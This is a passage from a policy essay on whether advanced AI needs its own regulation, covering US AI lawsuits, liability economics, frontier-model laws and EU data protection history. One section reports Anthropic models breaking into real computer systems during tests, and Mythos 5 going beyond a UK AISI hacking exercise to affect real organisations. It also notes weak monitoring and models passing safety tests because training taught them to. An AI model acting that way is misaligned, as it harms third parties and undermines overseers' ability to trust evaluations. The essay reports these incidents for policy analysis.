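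Teachout expects liability to work because investors will not fund a product that might bring ruinous lawsuits. Lawsuits did help make cars safer, which gives this view some support. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company might cause harm worth a hundred times its own value, the threat of damages covers only a small part of the risk, and investors may reasonably ignore the rest.

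The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, especially where errors are dangerous, which would give ordinary institutions time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes this spread from progress in AI methods and compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over restricting who may have powerful models. They do not reject every AI-specific rule, and they support incident reporting and other ways of gathering evidence.

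Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI improving slowly. It is least reassuring about harms that do not require wide adoption. A hospital may take ten years to trust a diagnostic system, but a criminal can use AI to look for flaws in the hospital's software without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools, and that the best defences, such as patches and e-mail filters, lie outside the model. Whether defenders will be quick enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by type of attack.

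### The record

US courts and agencies have been applying existing law to AI for several years, in some cases to systems older than ChatGPT. These are six of the best-known matters.

| Matter | Law used | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Rite Aid (facial recognition in shops) | Ban on unfair trade practices | Five-year ban on the company's use of the technology | Eleven years from first use to order |
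| *Mobley v. Workday* (hiring software) | Discrimination law | No ruling yet on whether the software discriminated | Over five years since the first complaint |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (death of a user aged 14) | Product liability, negligence | Settlement | At most fifteen months from suit |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (death of a user aged 16) | Product liability, negligence | OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 | Suit followed the death by four months |
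| *Walters v. OpenAI* (false accusation) | Defamation | OpenAI won | Nearly two years |
| Public Citizen and others against five AI developers | California unfair competition law | Pending | Filed 12 November 2026 |

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The agency did not need an AI statute to ban the company from using the technology, but its order came in December 2023, more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using it.

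The FTC has also used its power to police deception. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. In one, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Another was against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The FTC made its order against Rytr final in December 2024, under Khan, and set it aside a year later under new leadership, which thought the order burdened AI innovation. Dickinson warns that new AI laws would give officials discretion they could use politically, but Rytr's case shows that officials already have plenty of discretion under the FTC Act, a general statute from 1914.

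### Hiring software in court

*Mobley v. Workday* is the real case closest to that of the woman the recruitment tool rejected. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty, says he applied for 80 to 100 jobs, starting in 2018, with employers that used Workday's software. In June 2021 he filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. It dismissed the charge in November 2022, and he sued three months later (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). The court dismissed his first complaint but let him file another, which survived, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

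US discrimination law regulates employers, and Workday only sells them software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly handed it some of the screening of applicants. Statutes from the 1960s thus reached a software supplier without amendment, the kind of adaptation Dickinson expects from courts. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other applicants over forty to join the age claim. He had to meet only a "low bar" for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

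Proof has been harder to get. On 1 June 2026 the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The best evidence of whether the software discriminates may therefore never reach the court. Herbosch's proposal to add documentation duties to existing law would address this problem, at least if the records did not go through lawyers first.

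Workday denies that it made any of the disputed decisions. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to refuse nationwide classes, which could include millions of applicants. It also asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) also reports that Workday argues two different companies built the three disputed features and each customer decides whether to switch them on. If the judge agrees, thousands of applicants may have to sue separately, which few could afford. The hearing on the classes is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

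### Chatbots and self-harm

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to artificial characters, in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an intense relationship and that the product was defective. The company argued that the chatbots' words were constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defectively designed product. By January 2026 the parties had settled, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court ruled on the law.

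The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought similar claims against OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, and seven more suits over ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI responded to the Raines' suit that their son had misused the product.

Both companies changed their products while these cases were under way. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI announced a month later that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone, because legislators and regulators were also pressing the companies, and California passed a statute on companion chatbots that October. Still, the question of design reached a court through product liability law before it did through any AI-specific rule.

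The money to pay claims against Character.AI may be running out. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is seeking a buyer (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Such a filing generally halts private lawsuits against the company, and people with claims then compete with its other creditors. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their notice as a reservation of rights rather than an objection. The Oregon Department of Justice does not want the company to sell users' private conversations, some of them about mental health, to the highest bidder (*Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). General law lets the states weigh in here,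 but only at a late stage.

### False statements

Defamation looks like an easy case for existing law. Dickinson, following the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that a company can be liable for a false statement that no person composed. In 1983, a Georgia court applied this idea to a telephone directory in which the printer had changed a car repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear".

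Mark Walters, a radio host, tested the argument in the same state when he sued OpenAI in 2023. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT came with warnings that it could be wrong, and Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had been harmed. The ruling did not depend on the speaker being a machine, so Dickinson is right that the old law could handle the case. But that law gives people little protection if a general warning and a reasonable effort to reduce errors are usually enough to avoid liability. Robby Starbuck, an activist, sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled about three months later, in August 2025.

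### A suit to stop development

Those plaintiffs all complained of something that had already happened to them. But on 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

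California's unfair competition law is about as technology-neutral as a statute can be, and it lets a court forbid conduct before more harm occurs. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat. California courts may also decline a case that would require them to make complex economic policy. A judge who took this case would have to decide how safe a frontier model must be, without a statutory standard or an accident to examine. Dickinson wants to keep that decision from legislators because they know too little, but a single trial judge knows even less than they do.

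### Which harms, and how late

Existing law has worked fastest where the victim could see the wrong and knew whom to blame. A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, less than four months after they filed cases that ChatGPT had invented. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

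Existing law has been slowest to deal with statistical harms, such as a hiring tool that ranks older people lower, because nobody can detect the pattern from one rejection letter. Mobley's case has lasted longer than ChatGPT has been publicly available. By the time a court decides whether the software he complained about was unlawful, employers will probably be using different software.

Court records understate what general law achieves, because a company that fixes a product for fear of lawsuits leaves no case to record. Nobody knows how often that happens. Companies are more likely to do it when they expect to be caught and can afford to pay damages, but both conditions are least likely to hold for the harms that most worry advocates of AI-specific rules. No court has yet awarded damages for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and if one occurred, the developer might not have enough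 money to pay them.

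## What is the case for treating advanced AI as a distinct object of regulation?

Most people who want special rules for frontier models accept that existing law can deal with a biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot. They worry about rarer and larger dangers, and their argument has four premises. One model serves thousands of uses, so rules for particular uses don't address the model itself. Developers find out what a model can do only after training it. Some harms would be too large for any company to compensate. Only the developer has the information others would need to judge the risk.

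*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to make this argument in full for frontier models. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They leave out narrow systems, even deadly ones. Someone who builds a program to design toxic molecules presumably does so on purpose, so existing law can more easily hold that person responsible.

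### One model, many uses

A fault in a general-purpose model can affect every product that relies on it. If a recruitment tool, a tutoring app and a program that writes up doctors' notes share a model, its developer could correct the fault in all three at once. Anderljung and colleagues add that rules for sensitive sectors, such as policing or power supply, bind organisations that are easy to find. A criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack is outside those sectors and will not follow their rules.

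For everyday harms, this premise gives weaker support to AI-specific rules. An employer, for example, knows far better than a model's developer what a career gap means in a job application. General law can also cover a shared component without mentioning AI. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, applies to software and to the makers of defective components. So the premise supports duties on suppliers, but it supports AI-specific duties mainly where the danger comes from users who won't be deterred by rules about uses.

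### Abilities that surface late

Engineers can calculate roughly what load a bridge will bear from its drawings, but AI developers have no comparably reliable way to predict what a new model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Some researchers think this is partly because some tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. Even if they are right, developers cannot work out from the overall error rate which skills the next model will have.

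A model's abilities also grow after its release. Users discovered that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to new tools. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found that an obscure string of letters made it malfunction.

The capabilities of advanced AI can remain uncertain even after testing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities from these tasks. But METR also found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, so overall progress may be fairly predictable even when particular skills are not. Uncertainty about capabilities is a good reason to require tests before and after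 release, but it does not show that the tests will find anything dangerous.

### Harms too large to compensate

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations that determine when safety rules control a risk better than the threat of damages.

- *Knowledge.* If companies understand a risk better than the regulator does, liability is preferable, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
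- *Ability to pay.* A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. This favours regulation.
- *Escape from suit.* Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. This also favours regulation.
- *Administrative cost.* Courts have work to do only when someone claims to have suffered harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. This usually favours liability.

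Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its expected damages are $10 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. Suppose it can also buy safety measures for $20 million each, and each one halves the remaining risk. The first would reduce expected harm by $500 million but the firm's expected damages by only $5 million, so liability alone gives the firm no financial reason to buy it.

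| Measure | Risk afterwards | Cost | Expected harm it prevents | Expected damages it saves the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 2,000 | $20m | $500m | $5m |
| Second | 1 in 4,000 | $20m | $250m | $2.5m |
| Third | 1 in 8,000 | $20m | $125m | $1.3m |
| Fourth | 1 in 16,000 | $20m | $63m | $0.6m |
| Fifth | 1 in 32,000 | $20m | $31m | $0.3m |
| Sixth | 1 in 64,000 | $20m | $16m | $0.2m |

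Society would be better off if the firm bought the first five measures, for $100 million. A firm that cares only about money would buy none, since even the first costs four times what it would save the firm. Negligence law does not fix this, because even if a court ruled that reasonable care requires all five measures, the firm would pay less by ignoring the standard and accepting $10 million in expected damages than by spending $100 million.

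The result depends on how much the firm is worth. A developer worth $40 billion would just break even on the first measure, and one worth $640 billion would break even on the fifth. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth trillions of dollars, so on these figures liability should work well on it. But if victims could prove the cause only one time in ten, even a firm able to pay the full trillion would stop after two measures, because the third would save it only $12.5 million. A rich company may also put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, and its own value might collapse after a disaster.

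Managers have reasons other than money to avoid a catastrophe, so the example overstates their carelessness. Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance instead of telling them how to build models. The United States requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, but it also caps their combined liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion and inspects their reactors. Insurers of frontier models would have no past catastrophes on which to base their prices.

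In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that combining regulation with liability is generally best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would be without liability, and the threat of damages leads some of the riskier companies to exceed it. This suits frontier AI quite well because there are few developers to supervise, which keeps administrative costs down, and nobody in government can specify the ideal precautions.

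### What the developer knows

Advocates of special rules often argue for regulation on the grounds that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. By Shavell's reasoning, this favors liability instead, because a regulator who knows less will choose worse precautions. But liability works only if developers know their own risks, and there is growing evidence that they also find those risks hard to assess.

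In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The search found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth while collecting material for METR. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The outside review led Anthropic to evidence that it already held but that its first search had missed.

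Outside testers have also found problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

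Anthropic publishes its own estimates of catastrophic risk, and METR has reviewed them several times. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic put the risk from AI automating research and development at "very low". METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It found that Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The August report rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend, as "low". METR reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the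 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but did not remove anything.

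METR got much more access for its next assessment, which asked how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

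A sceptic can fairly point out that the outside evaluators kept agreeing that the risk was low, and that no statute was needed to get them in. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, those findings will stop being reassuring when a more capable model arrives. The evaluators also depended on Anthropic for access, and the public cannot check the evidence that mattered most. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even the demand for audits is ahead of the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests.

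This uncertainty limits what we can conclude from the worked example. If the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster were below 1 in 25,000, even the first $20 million measure would not be worth buying. Nobody can currently tell whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 25,000, and people who disagree about special rules for AI are often disagreeing about that number. For now, that favours duties to test and report over rules that assume a particular level of risk.

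### Which proposals became law

Legislators have mostly relied on such duties. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments develop safety standards, require developers to disclose information, protect whistleblowers and give a regulator power to enforce the standards. They wanted developers to assess dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to release a model, and monitor it after release.

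Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers and order them to withdraw a model. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and protect staff who raise concerns. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

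Neither the EU nor any US state requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only where evidence showed that other approaches were inadequate. They also proposed that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, which no legislature has adopted either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold they had floated, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

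### Defining the object

The American Enterprise Institute's complaint that nobody can define AI has some force for frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is too imprecise for a statute, and they disagree about how to improve it. If the law covers models with dangerous capabilities, someone has to assess a model's danger to know whether the law applies. If it covers the newest and most capable models, it will cover harmless models too. A compute threshold is simpler but, like other technical triggers, it goes out of date, because developers learn to do more with less computation.

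Governments faced a similar choice over genetically modified crops. In 1986 the United States decided to regulate the product rather than the process, so the agencies that already oversaw food, pesticides and plant pests would apply existing statutes to the new crops. From 1990 the EU regulated the process, requiring special approval for any genetically modified crop, whatever its traits. American farmers now grow modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land, while EU farmers grow only one modified maize, mostly in Spain. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food, which suggests that genetic modification, the EU's basis for requiring special approval, was a poor guide to danger.

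Both approaches worked poorly when gene editing arrived. In 2016 the US agriculture department let through a mushroom edited with the new CRISPR technique because the department checked for DNA from plant pests and the mushroom contained none. In 2018 the EU's highest court put gene-edited crops under the strict rules, even though older varieties created through random mutation with radiation remained exempt.

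The comparison with genetically modified crops helps opponents of AI-specific rules only if someone can examine the finished product. Scientists can measure the toxins in a maize plant, but METR could not establish how capable Mythos 5 was. The amount of computation used to train a model is also probably a better guide to danger than the use of gene-splicing was, because models trained with more computation tend to have broader abilities.

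### Whether the danger lies in the model

Another objection is that models are not dangerous in themselves. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and that the developer cannot tell which it will be. Rules about uses are better for that kind of skill. Their argument for regulating models is stronger for skills such as designing a pathogen, where a few malicious users could do enormous harm and the police would act too late to prevent it.

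Regulating developers works only while there are few of them, however. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that determine its output, and within a week other people had posted them on public websites. If dangerous capabilities spread this quickly, governments will also need defences outside the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour. For example, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies making DNA to order should screen out dangerous sequences. This rule would apply whether the customer got the idea from an AI, a textbook or a colleague.

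### Who gains

Anderljung and colleagues share Dickinson's worry that large companies will shape special rules in their own favour. They add that licences could concentrate power in the firms that get them. Some of the paper's authors worked for such companies.

The laws passed so far mostly avoid this problem by applying their heaviest duties to the largest developers, so new entrants face fewer obligations than OpenAI does. Lobbying over federal law is a bigger concern. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted, which would have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed. Both the criticism and the reply can be true, and the bill shows that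 an AI-specific statute can be weaker than the rules it replaces.

### Reactors, drugs and pathogens

Advocates often support special rules by analogy with other dangerous industries. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, wrongly claims that the United States "did not wait for a reactor to melt down" before creating an independent nuclear regulator. An experimental reactor partly melted in 1955, and a power reactor near Detroit did so in 1966. Congress did not create a separate regulator until 1974. Before then, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both licensing and promoting reactors.

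Comparing AI to reactors or medicines also has problems. Reactors need scarce materials that inspectors can detect, engineers understand the physics of a meltdown, and nobody can copy a reactor the way they can copy a model. Medicines are closer in one respect, because a company has to test a drug before selling it. But a drug trial measures the effect of a fixed molecule on patients with a particular illness, while a model has no single purpose and its developer may change it every few weeks. Drug trials also don't have to anticipate users who are trying to make the product do harm.

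Anderljung and colleagues offer a better comparison, the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register, secure their stocks, follow handling rules and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. A thief could grow more of a stolen pathogen, just as they could copy a stolen model. But officials can list the pathogens by name, which they cannot do for dangerous models that nobody has trained yet.

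## What does the history of data protection show?

Data protection law governs how organisations collect and use information about people. It is more than fifty years old, which makes it the longest test so far of whether general rules can keep up with computing. Like lawmakers considering advanced AI today, those who wrote the first data protection statutes had to plan for machines that nobody had built yet.

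### From computers to data

Data protection is now the standard example of technology-neutral law, but it began as law about one technology, the computer. In 1965 the German state of Hesse adopted a long-term plan and collected data on a large scale for it, and in 1969 it authorised a single computer system for state and local records. Critics feared that computers would give officials an advantage over the legislature and that citizens would lose their privacy, according to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019).

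Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in October 1970. It covered only computers and only public bodies, since hardly anyone else could afford a computer. Papakonstantinou's *Some words for his unique contribution to the EU data protection acquis* (2023) is a tribute to the act's drafter, Spiros Simitis, who knew from postwar Greece what governments could do to people with paper files on their political beliefs. Spiecker gen. Döhmann's *The More the Merrier* groups early data protection with the law on atomic energy and genetic engineering. Sweden's act of 1973 was even closer to today's proposals to license AI, because it required a permit from a new inspection board for any computer register of people. As computers spread, the permit system became unmanageable, and in the 1980s Sweden kept permits only for more sensitive registers.

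Data protection law was slow to become technology-neutral. Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty of 1981, focused on automated processing. The EU's 1995 directive added structured paper files, partly because governments said that many of their databases were still on paper. The Commission had proposed that directive on 5 November 1990, with centrally managed mainframes and desktop PCs in mind. Kelleher (2015) points out in *EU Data Protection Law* that those assumptions held for only a few more days, because Tim Berners-Lee was about to propose the World Wide Web.

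Courts soon had to apply the directive to the web. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made a web page about her fellow volunteers and mentioned that one of them had hurt her foot. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had processed personal data, although lawmakers had not been thinking of home pages when they wrote the directive. The directive also restricted transfers of personal data out of Europe. Because people anywhere can read a web page, a literal reading of that rule would have stopped ordinary people from putting almost anything about others online. The Court avoided this by holding that Lindqvist had not made a "transfer", partly because lawmakers could not have meant the rule to cover web pages when the internet was so new.

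The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, more than six years after the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). This history gives some support to those who want AI-specific rules, because lawmakers began with rules for computers and generalised them after 25 years of experience. But the parts of the Hesse act that lasted had little to do with computers. According to Papakonstantinou, its 17 articles already gave people rights over their data, created an independent authority and limited how much data officials could collect.

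### How the GDPR stays neutral

The preamble to the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) says that protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used". Otherwise companies could escape the law by changing techniques. The GDPR achieves this neutrality mostly through broad definitions.

- *Personal data* means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A career gap on a named applicant's form is personal data, and so is the score that a recruitment tool gives the applicant.
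- *Processing* means doing almost anything with the data, from collecting to deleting it.
- The *controller*, who decides why and how to process the data, is normally the employer in the hiring case. The tool's supplier is a *processor*, which handles the data on the employer's behalf. If the supplier uses the applications to train its own model, it becomes a controller for that purpose.
- *Purpose limitation* means that an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them.

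What counts as personal data also changes with technology. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, given the technology of the time. If better software makes it possible to recognise people in a supposedly anonymous dataset, the GDPR applies to that dataset without having to be amended. Cookies and radio tags appear in the preamble as examples, so the law does not depend on them.

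Purpose limitation has adapted less well. *Regime Change?* (Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, 2016) found that it had both benefits and drawbacks for big data, where companies look for new uses for data they hold. Training a general-purpose model fits the principle even less well, because the developer uses posts that people wrote for their friends to build something without a settled purpose. The concept of the "controller" also remains from the 1995 directive, along with the assumption, which Reed criticised, that somebody decides what happens to the data.

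### The cookie rule

EU lawmakers drafted a related rule very differently. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, amended in 2009, generally requires a website to get consent before it stores information on a visitor's device or reads what is already there, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. In practice this is a rule about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Because the rule depends on where the information is stored, it covers even a harmless cookie that counts visits. In 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed, in a case against the lottery company Planet49, that it applies even if the information is not personal data. But a company that recognises people by their login and keeps its records on its own servers may fall outside the rule. The rule therefore covers both too much and too little, a problem Bennett Moses calls wrong scope.

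The best-known result of data protection law is the consent banner, but on most banners visitors' choices depend more on the design than on what they want. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested different designs on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would accept third-party cookies if the banner asked about each purpose separately and ticked nothing in advance. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used the five leading banner suppliers, and found that only 11.8% met the minimum legal conditions. In their experiment with 40 people, moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

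This is a weaker argument against technology-specific rules than it seems. The cookie rule's odd scope comes from its technical trigger, but the banners also come from the decision to rely on consent, which the technology-neutral GDPR defines strictly. The cookie rule has also been easier to enforce. France's regulator inspected Google's websites in June 2021, found that refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them, and announced a €150 million fine in January 2022. Google added a "reject all" button that spring. Google's GDPR fine of more than €400 million came in September 2026, on complaints dating back as far as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

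### Automated decisions

The idea behind Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, is much older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on a computer profile, and the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a similar idea across the EU. Under Article 22, a company can make a fully automated decision with serious effects only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents.

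For years companies avoided Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by keeping a person in the process, however little the person did. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA disclosed the score but withheld the weights behind it as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. In February 2025, in the case of a customer who had failed a credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible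 account of how a system used their data.

The SCHUFA ruling resembles the American decision that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, since both courts extended an old rule to the supplier of a score. The SCHUFA ruling would help the woman with the career gap if the recruiter merely confirmed the tool's rejections, but much less if the recruiter used the score as one factor among several. The Court did not say where the line between these cases falls. Its ruling came more than five years after the loan applicant first sought an explanation.

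### ChatGPT in Italy

Data protection regulators were the first European authorities to act against a general-purpose AI product. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and ten days after a bug exposed some users' data, Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 28 months later. Wery's *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* (2023) criticised the ban as hasty and thinly reasoned, and said it missed the main issues that AI raises for the GDPR. But within weeks the ban led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduce an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

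In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, chiefly for training its models without first identifying a legal basis, telling people too little, failing to report the data breach and not checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings.

The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish office on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before that date. The court ruled that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because nobody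 had yet made a final decision. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland probably has no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI's Irish office existed, so perhaps no regulator can punish OpenAI for the launch. It adds that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company under investigation in about a dozen European countries, could end all of those cases by opening an EU office. The problem comes from how the GDPR divides power among regulators. Its neutral definition of personal data did not prevent this, and an AI statute that divided power the same way would have the same weakness.

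Regulators have achieved more by pressure than by punishment.

| Regulator and company | What changed | Formal result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Privacy notice, opt-out from training, age check | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 |
| Ireland and Meta, 2024 | Training on public posts paused for nearly a year, then resumed with clearer notices and an easier way to object | No fine |
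| Ireland and X, 2024 | X stopped using EU users' posts to train its Grok chatbot | Court case ended by agreement |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Regulator restricted use of Italian users' data | Restriction still in force in March 2026 |
| Italy and Character.AI, 2026 | Not reported | €158,000 fine |

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* report on Character.AI lists a poor privacy notice, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors. American courts had been hearing claims about the app's effect on children since 2024.

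The Irish regulator also reviews products before launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which companies bring the regulator new AI products while the design can still change, and reports that such cases rose sharply between 2021 and 2025. In December 2026 the regulator announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read (*DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)). General law can therefore control AI before harm occurs, but quiet negotiation gives other companies and the public few precedents. The Cross-Border Data Forum found no other final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch, although regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany had all opened investigations.

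### Personal data inside a model

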